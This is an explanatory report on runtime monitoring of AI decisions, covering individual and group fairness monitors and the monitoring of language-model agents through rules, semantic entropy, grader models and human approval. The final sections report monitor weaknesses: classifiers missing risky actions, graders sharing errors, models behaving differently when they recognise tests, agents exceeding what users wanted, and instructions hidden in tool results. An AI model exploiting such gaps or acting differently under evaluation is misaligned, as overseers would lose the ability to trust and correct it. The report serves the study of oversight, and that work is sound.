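D is the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities. When a bank either grants or refuses a loan, D is the difference between the two people's chances of getting it. If two borrowers are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

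Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Biewer and colleagues restate it for systems that always give the same score for the same input:

dₒᵤₜ(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L · dᵢₙ(i₁, i₂)

Here P is the scoring system, i₁ and i₂ are the data on two applicants, dᵢₙ is the distance between these data, and dₒᵤₜ is the distance between the resulting scores. The constant L is the most the scores may differ per unit of distance between the applicants' data.

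Biewer and colleagues find this condition hard to use in a monitor. It covers every pair of possible inputs, which is too many to check, and a violation between two people who don't exist counts as much as one that denies a real person a place. L is also a crude limit because it caps only the ratio between the two distances.

### A contract with an adjustable limit

Their own version, func-fairness, replaces L with a function f that can set a different limit for each input distance. The two distance measures and f together make up a fairness contract. A system satisfies the contract for a set of actual applicants if, for each of these applicants i and every possible input i′,

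dₒᵤₜ(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dᵢₙ(i, i′))

The monitor can compare a real applicant, i, with invented ones. Comparing the university's 4,096 applicants only with one another would be simpler, but Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taming the AI Monster* that detection would then depend too much on chance. The monitor would detect unfairness towards Alexa only if someone with the right grades and institution happened to apply in the same year. Invented applicants solve this problem, although some of them will be implausible. Biewer and colleagues accept this drawback because a competent reviewer can usually recognise an implausible counterpart and dismiss the flag, but she can do nothing about a case that never reaches her.

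The contract also has to be the same for everyone. If the university adjusted the distances or f with particular applicants in mind, the monitor could introduce unfairness of its own.

To measure how close a pair comes to breaking the contract, the monitor calculates a fairness score:

F(i, i′) = f(dᵢₙ(i, i′)) − dₒᵤₜ(P(i), P(i′))

F is the difference the contract permits minus the difference the system produces. It is negative if the system treats the two applicants more differently than the contract permits.

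### A worked example from hiring

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an invented hiring system. Other software first gives each applicant five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills. The hiring system converts each mark into a subscore of at most 0.2 and adds them up. The monitor calculates the input distance between two applicants by squaring the differences between their marks, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The output distance is the difference between their total scores.

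A job applicant named John (not the John in the admissions scenario) has a mark of 0.5 in four categories and 0.20 in skills. The four marks add 0.12 each to his score and the skills mark adds 0.05, for a total of 0.53. Synthia, an invented applicant, has the same marks except for a 0.19 in skills. That is just below the system's minimum for skills, so she gets only 0.02 for them and 0.50 in total. The input distance is √(0.01² / 5), or about 0.0045, and the output distance is 0.03. Biewer and colleagues consider such a small jump normal and fair, but a Lipschitz condition permits it only if L is at least about 6.7.

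In a modified version of the system, the jump is much larger and comes at a skill mark of 0.13. John's skills now contribute 0.19 to his total of 0.67. Synclair, another invented applicant, has a skill mark of 0.13 and otherwise the same marks as John. Her skills contribute only 0.01 to her total of 0.49. The input distance is √(0.07² / 5), or about 0.0313, and the output distance is 0.18. Biewer and colleagues consider it unfair for such a small gap in skills to have such a large effect. But with L = 6.7, the Lipschitz condition allows a difference of about 0.21, so the modified system passes.

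It passes because the Lipschitz condition looks only at steepness. Between John and Synclair, the score changes by 5.8 times the input distance, which is less than the 6.7 times between John and Synthia, even though the jump is six times as large. Func-fairness can permit steep changes over short distances and forbid them over longer ones. In the example, f is defined in three pieces:

- For input distances d up to 0.01, f(d) = 0.001 + 8d.
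- For distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1, f(d) = 0.001 + 4d.
- For distances above 0.1, f(d) = 0.001 + 2d.

| | John and Synthia, original system | John and Synclair, modified system |
|---|---|---|
| Input distance | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
| Output distance | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Permitted by L = 6.7 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Permitted by f | 0.037 | 0.126 |
| Fairness score F | 0.007 | −0.054 |
| Normalised score (F divided by the permitted difference) | 0.18 | −0.43 |

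The normalised score of −0.43 means that the difference between John and Synclair is 43% larger than the contract permits.

This f allows scores to differ by up to 0.081 at an input distance of 0.01, but by only 0.041 just beyond that distance. So somebody who differs slightly more from John can be required to have a score closer to his. Biewer and colleagues offer the function only as an illustration and expect real ones to be more sophisticated. If the first two pieces were joined so that the limit never fell as input distance grew, the limit for John and Synclair would rise from 0.126 to 0.166, and they would still narrowly violate the contract.

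Whether the monitor reacts to the jump also depends on how close an applicant is to it. Someone with John's other marks and a skill mark of 0.25 benefits from the same jump, but the input distance to Synclair is now 0.054, and f allows their scores to differ by 0.216 at that distance. This pair would pass because their scores differ only in the skill subscore, which never exceeds 0.2. The monitor would need a different invented applicant to detect a violation.

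### How the monitor searches

The monitor has to find a counterpart like Synclair by itself. It uses a method called simulated annealing, a partly random search for the lowest value of a function:

1. The monitor starts with an invented applicant identical to the real one.
2. It proposes a new invented applicant based on the current one, for example by changing one of the marks.
3. It runs the scoring system on the proposed applicant and calculates F for the pair.
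4. If this F is the lowest so far, it stores the pair as the worst one found.
5. It decides whether to continue from the proposed applicant or go back to the previous one. If F has fallen, it always continues from the new one. If F has risen, it does so with probability exp(−β × increase in F), where β is a setting chosen beforehand.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the time runs out.
7. It divides the lowest F by the difference permitted for that pair, and reports the result together with the real applicant's score, the invented applicant and the invented applicant's score.

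The invented applicant in the report is the witness, because it lets the reviewer see where the number comes from.

Step 5 prevents the search from getting stuck by sometimes accepting a higher value of F. If the monitor accepted only lower values, it would stop making progress at any applicant whose immediate neighbours all had higher ones, even if a much worse pair existed further away. With β = 100 (an invented setting), it accepts an increase of 0.01 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.05 less than 1% of the time. Moving to a less suspicious applicant takes time but doesn't lose the worst pair found so far, which is already stored.

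The search minimises F and normalises it only at the end, so the witness it reports may not be the pair that exceeds its limit by the largest proportion. Suppose the contract permits a difference of 0.01 for one pair and the system produces 0.03, three times the limit. F is then −0.02 and the normalised score is −2. The monitor would still report John and Synclair, who exceed their limit by only 43%, because their F of −0.054 is lower.

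### What the score proves

Biewer and colleagues prove that if the monitor reports a negative score, the system violates the contract for that applicant. The proof is short because the witness itself demonstrates the violation. Anyone with access to the system can enter both applicants, compare their scores and check the result against f.

A positive score doesn't prove the opposite, because the search may have run out of time before finding a violation (the monitor is sound but not complete). If each of the five marks in the hiring example had two decimal places, there would be about 10.5 billion possible applicants. Scoring them all would take about four months at a thousandth of a second each.

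Even a perfect normalised score of 1 may mean very little. The search begins by comparing John with himself, which gives an output distance of 0 and an F of f(0), or 0.001 in the example. John and Synthia have a higher F, 0.007, so they would not replace this starting pair as the worst one found. Unless the search found a pair with an F below 0.001, the monitor would report a score of 1, with John as his own witness. With this f, positive scores can't show much about how robustly a system treats people fairly, although Biewer and colleagues suggest that they measure this. They do warn that the display should not imply that a system has been proved fair to someone just because the monitor found no counterexample.

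A negative score also does not prove discrimination, which Biewer and colleagues define as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without a justifying reason. They don't think software can settle whether a reason justifies the difference, so they want a person to judge each violation.

### What Unica can do with a pair

The fairness score depends only on how much two outputs differ. It doesn't show which one is wrong, so Unica, the reviewer in the admissions scenario, has to work this out for each of her three flags.

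Alexa's institution ranked higher than her counterpart's, so the ranking can't explain why she did worse, and it was reasonable to look into the institutions themselves. In the version by Baum and colleagues, Unica must decide a case herself if she suspects unfairness, so Alexa would no longer be rejected on her score alone.

John's flag could have meant that the system had underrated his counterpart, but Unica concluded from John's weak record that it had overrated him, so he lost his place in the next round because of the flag. Eugene's flag did not change the outcome.

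Unica needs to know a lot about admissions to make these judgements, and Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may not be able to interpret the results. A reviewer who assumed that every negative score meant an applicant deserved better would have helped John as well as Alexa.

### Who decides which people are similar

All of these results depend on the contract, which someone has to write. In the hiring example, the distance gives all five marks equal weight. Suppose the employer decides that skills matter more and counts differences in them double, while keeping the largest possible distance at 1. The distance between John and Synclair rises from 0.031 to about 0.049, and the limit rises to about 0.199. Their difference of 0.18 is now acceptable, although neither the system nor the applicants have changed.

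*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives a medical example of why comparing raw data isn't enough to judge whether two people are similar. A young, obese person and an old, fit person have very different data, but they may have a similar risk of stroke. Recognising this takes medical knowledge. Judging similarity can also take moral judgement, for instance when a university decides whether to treat two applicants as similar if they earned the same grades but one of them worked nights.

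*Fairness Through Awareness* assumes that a suitable distance exists. Biewer and colleagues note that Dwork and colleagues expect any distance used in practice to be an approximation, and suggest that software might learn it from data. *The Fairness Field Guide* leaves the choice to the people who set the policy, but says this is not simple. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Ilvento's proposal to have a human arbiter judge who is similar. That could help define the distance, but the arbiter could be biased too.

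Biewer and colleagues call the choice of a suitable contract an open research question and say they have no default to recommend. Their main defence is that func-fairness makes the choice explicit, so a regulator or certifier can read the contract and object to it. They argue that such bodies share responsibility for ensuring that the parameters are adequate. This is an advantage over leaving each reviewer to apply a private idea of similarity, but it doesn't help a university choose a contract before the next admissions round.

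### Other limits of the method

These are toy examples, and Biewer and colleagues say the monitor isn't ready for real use. The admissions scenario, including its three flags, was written to show what such a monitor could do. Nobody has measured how many flags a realistic contract would produce for 4,096 real applicants, or how many of those flags a reviewer would find justified.

The monitor also checks only for unfairness that the scoring system introduces. If a school gives some pupils lower marks than they deserve, the system's scores can be unfair even if it treats all marks consistently. The monitor does not check for unfairness in how a reviewer interprets a score or in the final decision.

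The monitor can also miss differences between groups. Suppose a system lowers an applicant's score slightly for each place their institution is lower in the ranking, and applicants from one ethnic group mostly attend institutions far down the list. Similar applicants get nearly the same score, so no pair violates the contract, but the average scores of the two groups are far apart. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives conditions on the distance under which individual fairness produces equal results for groups. Roughly, the groups must already be similar on the whole, as measured by that distance.

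Biewer and colleagues propose logging the monitor's results and checking later whether some groups have more violations than others. The university could do this without giving data on race or gender to the scoring system or even to Unica. This check would reveal a system that often makes unfair jumps for one group, but not the gradual penalty for lower-ranked institutions, because that produces no violations.

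Applicants could also exploit the witness. Someone with a skill mark of 0.13 who learned about the jump in the modified hiring system would know that a slightly better mark would add 0.18 points, and might take a short course or exaggerate a language skill. Biewer and colleagues suggest restricting access to the results, which would protect the system but also deny Alexa the best evidence that it had treated her unfairly.

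### Comparing people with earlier applicants

The search also requires the monitor to run the scoring system on invented people many times for every real one. A deployer that buys scores from an outside provider may not have the access to do this, or may have to pay for each query.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a monitor that needs only the actual inputs and outputs. It stores every past decision. For each new one, it looks for earlier people whose data are within a fixed distance of the new person's but whose results differ by more than a fixed amount. It reports all of them as a witness set for human experts to examine.

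The simplest approach is to compare each new case with every stored one, which takes longer as the record grows. Gupta and colleagues speed up the search with periodically rebuilt indexes, among other methods. Their monitors took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters.

An alarm from Clemont proves that the system breaks the general rule that similar inputs must get similar outputs. If there is no alarm, the decisions so far have been consistent with one another, but the system may still be unfair to people who have not applied yet. Gupta and colleagues consider this acceptable because they care about the inputs that really occur. Baum and colleagues disagree, since they want to find unfairness to Alexa even if nobody similar has applied.

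The order of applications also matters. The monitor has no one to compare the first applicant with, so if the system treats her unfairly, the monitor can notice only when a similar person later gets a different result. By then she may already have been rejected. This is a problem for a bank that answers loan requests within minutes, but a university could avoid it by collecting all applications before deciding.

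### Estimating differences between groups

To detect a difference between groups, a monitor has to look at many decisions together. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe monitors that watch a stream of decisions and update an estimate after each one. They use a bank as an example, and the estimate can track several measures of fairness:

- Demographic parity is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan.
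- Disparate impact is the ratio between these chances.
- Equal opportunity is the difference in chances among only those applicants who would repay on time.

Equal opportunity is the hardest to monitor in practice, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

The monitor reports an interval and a confidence level instead of a single number. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The observed difference is 10 percentage points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24, so there may be no real difference. With the same approval rates and 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 14. The standard formula is approximate, but Henzinger and colleagues prove that their intervals have the stated confidence level even for short sequences. Each update of the monitor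 took less than a millisecond.

A reviewer who checks the interval often needs a stronger guarantee than one who checks it once. With a pointwise guarantee of 95%, the interval has at least a 95% chance of being right at any particular moment. But if she watches it through thousands of decisions, the risk of a false alarm at some point can be much higher than 5%. A uniform guarantee of 95% means there is at least a 95% chance that the interval is right at every moment, including future ones. Uniform intervals are wider and need more data to reveal the same difference, but they suit a reviewer who watches a live display and may step in at any time.

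Henzinger and colleagues also define fairness by what a system does in the actual sequence of decisions, rather than what it would do on average. They illustrate the difference with two coins, one that lands on heads 90% of the time and one that lands on tails 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses only that one. Heads and tails are equally likely before the pick, so the process is fair on average. But every actual sequence is heavily biased, with a gap of 80 percentage points in favour of either heads or tails. Similarly, a lender could choose at random between two scoring models with opposite biases and keep the one it picked. The process could be fair on average, but the chosen model would still reject applicants whom the other would have favoured.

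These guarantees assume that the decisions follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The chain's probabilities can be unknown but must not change, so the assumption fails if a bank changes its lending policy during monitoring. If the monitor can't observe part of the state, such as applicants' credit scores, the guarantees also assume that the process has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and someone has to supply an upper limit on how long settling takes. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) extends the approach to measures of fairness that vary over time.

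Group monitors need to store only a few running counts, but the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and that is often sensitive information. The verdict also concerns the system as a whole. If the interval shows that a bank favours one group by at least 6 points, it doesn't show which rejected applicants should have received a loan, so the reviewer can't use it to correct individual decisions. She has to work out why the difference exists and whether the bank should keep using the system.

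### From intervals to working tools

Some of this monitoring is already commercially available. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and sends an alert when a measure's confidence interval falls outside a permitted range. Two widely used open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, assess a model only at a single point in time.

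Judging each period separately can miss a small but persistent problem. Suppose the permitted difference between two groups is 5 percentage points and the actual difference is 7 every week. If there are few applicants, the weekly interval may always include 5, so no alert follows. A CUSUM monitor (short for cumulative sum) adds up the excess instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

Here gₜ is the difference measured in week t, k is the permitted difference, and S starts at 0. If the excess is 2 points each week, S reaches 10 after five weeks, and a monitor with a threshold of 10 raises an alert. Weeks below the permitted difference lower S, so chance variations tend to cancel out. *KAISEN* (2026) applies the method to differences between groups of patients in clinical risk models, where fairness can get worse while average performance looks stable. The paper describes this as an initial probe,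 well short of a validated clinical tool.

More data helps less when the true difference is close to the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies an auditor who keeps querying a model until the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. In its experiments, results were ambiguous near the regulatory threshold, and measures that use only some of the cases, such as equal opportunity, were harder to audit. A monitor will therefore be slowest to reach a verdict on systems that narrowly comply or fail.

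Researchers have also tried to make group monitors easier for overseers to use. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) expressed fairness rules in RTLola, a language for specifying monitors. Their later tool, *FairMon*, shortens these rules and plots the results as they change. Users can set a warning in a single line for when the difference between two groups exceeds a threshold, and the plot shows violations as red bars. The warning uses an estimate without a confidence interval, although users can pull the estimate towards an assumed value while there is little data.

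Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on content moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to an EU database in December 2025. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, perhaps because the German-speaking moderators had weekends off. This pattern gives an overseer a reason to ask how the company staffs its moderation, but it doesn't show whether any decision was wrong.

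Software could also correct the decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) belongs to a small line of work on shields, programs that intervene during use to keep a sequence of decisions fair. Henzinger and colleagues say their earlier enforcement tools required precise knowledge of the probabilities of inputs and outputs, which monitors don't need. A shield also acts before anyone has asked whether the difference was justified, a judgement that Biewer and colleagues want to leave to a person.

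### Do fairness monitors help reviewers?

No published user study appears to have tested a runtime fairness monitor. Biewer and colleagues planned to have people make hiring decisions with and without their monitor, but Baum and colleagues were still calling for such tests in 2024. Baumeister and colleagues designed FairMon for human oversight but tested it on data rather than with human overseers.

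The closest evidence comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 48 people in the US without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from altered court data. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how racially biased the AI was overall. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right only half the time. Unlike the monitor in the admissions scenario, the chart did not compare each candidate with a similar hypothetical person.

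Daish and colleagues measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with AI recommendations and 11 with the chart as well. Gaps between male and female candidates shrank similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. With the chart, the average usability rating fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

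The gaps may be smaller with the chart only because participants made more decisions with it. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and Daish and colleagues measured the size of each gap regardless of its direction. Measured this way, chance produces gaps even if nobody is biased, and these shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone with a 60% probability of judging each candidate correctly, whatever their race, would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The measured gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the number of decisions, but the close match makes the study weak evidence that the chart reduced bias.

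Averaged across participants, the share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% to 63%. But more than half of all refusals must have been correct even when people decided alone, because half of the candidates had reoffended and about 60% of all decisions were right. The 45% is lower because the average gives every participant equal weight, including those who very rarely refused parole.

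Even after watching a short video explaining the chart, participants identified which group the bias harmed only 60% of the time. Unica's task is harder because she has to understand a number and also judge whether the invented applicant behind it is a fair comparison.

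## Monitoring language models and agents in high-risk uses

The monitors described so far check a score, a label or a rectangle around a runway, but much of what a language model produces when it reads job applications is text. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a system for screening CVs, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. A language model from an outside company extracts facts from each CV and the job description. Either the software or the language model scores how well the two match, and the software ranks the applicants. A recruiter receives a shortlist and makes the final decision.

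A monitor can't check a language model's summary of a CV against a single right answer, because many summaries can be right, and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single word. If a CV lists a job as an intensive-care nurse since March 2020, part-time since 2023, then "more than six years in intensive care" and "ICU nurse since 2020, recently part-time" are both fair summaries. The model can also write a different summary of the same CV on a second run, which can lead to a different score. A monitor that compares applicants with hypothetical ones would therefore have to score each of them several times to tell unfair treatment from chance.

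The text doesn't come with a single confidence value either. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 40-token answer 1.5%, though the longer one may be just as true. Developers can correct for length, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that token probabilities still mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to word them. An employer that uses a closed model may not receive these probabilities, and it has no access to the model's internal features, so it can't draw boxes around them. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps in technical information make it hard for deployers to oversee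 the system.

Agents add another difficulty because they act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that plan several steps and carry them out through other software, with little human involvement. The recruitment agent it describes ranks candidates, books interviews, drafts rejection emails and conducts first interviews by chat. Suppose this agent misreads "March 2020 – present" on a nurse's CV as a job that ended in 2020. It ranks her near the bottom, writes her a polite rejection and closes her file. Each later step follows correctly from the one before, so a monitor that examined only the email would not detect the error.

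Harm can arise even when every step is correct and permitted. For example, an agent may disclose an applicant's illness by reading the medical note attached to an application, summarising the application and emailing the summary to the hiring team, although none of these steps would disclose it alone.

### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules, like the range checks on the runway program. A format rule can require a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. A source rule can require the model to quote the line of the CV that supports each claim, and software can check that the line appears in the CV. An action rule can let the agent read applications and propose interview times but not send emails outside the company.

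When an output breaks a rule, for example by quoting a line that doesn't exist, the reviewer sees which rule it broke and can confirm the violation in seconds. But a genuine quotation can accompany a false claim. The line "Worked alongside the intensive-care team" passes the rule on sources even if the model cites it as evidence of experience in intensive care.

Anthropic has published field data on rules for actions by its programming agent, Claude Code. Programming is mostly not a high-risk use under the Act, but the agent, like a recruitment agent, must either go ahead or ask someone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without a request. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly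 as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Software can apply such a rule correctly and still let almost any dangerous action through.

Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules and handles actions according to their risk, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. It always allows actions that only read, such as searching files. It also always allows edits to files in the current project, because the user can inspect and undo them. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including commands and web requests.

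Exempting file edits from the classifier lets risky actions through. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes, second-hand, a stress test with 128 ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. Many of them were file edits that never reached the classifier. A recruitment agent allowed to edit internal notes without a check would have a similar gap, since a false note can decide who gets an interview.

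### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another way to find unreliable answers is to ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used this method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so a new run may well produce a different one. Their measure, semantic entropy, is high when the answers differ in meaning and low when they differ only in wording.

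Suppose the monitor asks five times how long an applicant has worked in intensive care, and the model gives these answers:

- "Four years."
- "She has worked in intensive care for four years."
- "Her intensive-care experience amounts to 4 years."
- "Six years."
- "Two years."

The monitor first groups the answers by meaning. Another language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. Here there are three groups. In the simpler version of the method, the probability pₖ of a meaning is the share of answers in its group, and the semantic entropy is

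H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 3 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Six years | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Two years | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 0.950 |

*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. For five answers the maximum is ln 5, or 1.609, so the score here is 0.59. Five answers with the same meaning would score 0. If the monitor treated every wording as a separate answer, the score would be 1, even though three of the five answers agree.

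A reviewer could work with the entropy score alone, but the groups of answers are more useful, because "four, six or two years" directs her to the dates in the CV. She also has to know which group the recorded answer belongs to, since the score measures how much the answers to the question vary overall, and the recorded answer might be the only one that says "two years".

The grouping can also go wrong. If the third answer were "four years, from 2020 to 2024", it would imply "four years" but not the reverse, so a strict check would put it in its own group and raise the score to 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues had a false alarm of this kind when some answers gave a full date and another gave only the year.

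Checking longer texts takes far more computation. The monitor has to break a summary into individual claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question. With 20 claims, two questions per claim and three new answers per question, the monitor has to generate 120 extra answers for one applicant.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording. These figures are averages over 30 combinations of tasks and models, all now old.

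More recent evidence shows a weakness of semantic entropy in long texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims of four small language models against the web. A claim was up to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. False claims that directly followed another were nearly four times as numerous as those that began a run, yet their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. This could happen because a model continues from its own invention as if it were true. Once a summary contains an invented diploma, the model may describe what the applicant studied in much the same way each time. A threshold that just catches the first false claim will tend to miss more of the later ones, though the study's figures aren't miss rates, which depend on the threshold.

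Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always ignores part-time work, all five answers will agree and the score will be 0.

### A second model as grader

A second language model can catch some of these consistent errors if it doesn't make the same ones. It receives the CV, the first model's output and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. The reviewer sees the verdict and, if the designers ask for one, a written reason.

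The classifier in Claude Code is a grader of this kind. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and reasons at length before deciding only if that check flags the action. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the full procedure wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The longer reasoning also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full procedure missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full procedure's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite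 the project's history.

Staged cases are easier to collect, but models may recognise them as tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, and that this affected its behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that pre-release tests suggest several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

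### Errors that graders share

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models as graders of 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions in free text, and the graders judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. Goel and colleagues also gave the models the questions as multiple choice to measure how similar their mistakes were.

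Their measure, CAPA, takes the agreement between two models and removes what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, and with more than two options it treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

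All nine grading models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

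CV screening shows the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and rated 450 pairs by hand for comparison. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a mistaken rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

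Their results on multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. When two models were both wrong on a question with four options, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A grader that would give the same wrong answer accepts it, which is a miss. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, which is a false alarm.

Buying the grader from another company doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such models are each wrong 8% of the time, the probability that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

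0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

So if one of them made the choice and another checked it, the checker would miss about 60% of the errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Several graders also provide less evidence than the same number of independent graders when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues calculate the effective number of graders as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They built ten graders by giving each of five small open-weight models two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

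### What independence would require

Errors overlapped much less between the strongest models and the small ones, with a correlation of 0.07. At that correlation, a small model that is right 66% of the time would miss about 45% of the errors made by a model that is right 92% of the time. This is better than 60%, but the small model would also object to about a third of the correct choices. A grader has to be good at the task as well as independent, and the models that are good at it tend to make the same mistakes.

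A different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two graders of a different type, called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include unstated conventions and an overly literal reading of the criteria. If an employer's criteria ask for "five years' experience" and don't mention part-time work, every grader may misapply them in the same way. Clarifying the rule would then help more than adding another grader.

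Designers can also make a grader more independent by controlling what it reads. Claude Code's classifier runs on a Claude model, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of the agent's actions because an attacker could hide instructions in them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on the test of overeager actions. For CVs, a grader could extract the dates from the original document before it receives the first model's summary. It then couldn't copy a mistake from the summary, but it might still make the same mistake when reading the CV.

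The deployer then has to measure how much independence remains. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and grader against known right answers, and Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted examples. The important figure is the share of the first model's errors that the grader accepts, which can't be determined from the grader's overall accuracy. A small set may contain too few errors to estimate that share reliably. If a screening model is wrong on 8% of CVs, a set of 100 checked CVs will contain only about eight errors.

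### Approval before an action

An employer can also have the agent wait for a person's approval, which makes the reviewer a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Before a rejection goes out, the reviewer would see the draft, the recipient and ideally the facts behind the decision. Similarly, Claude Code shows the user the command the agent is about to run.

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all such requests. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%, and by August 2026 it was 97%. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands. To find out what happens with dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%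 after 50 or more requests. (How fatigue and trust affect reviewers is a question for psychology.)

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers might also have read more carefully if their own projects had been at risk. Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less directly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and a model graded the harm,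 so shared errors could affect this comparison too.

### Matching oversight to each action

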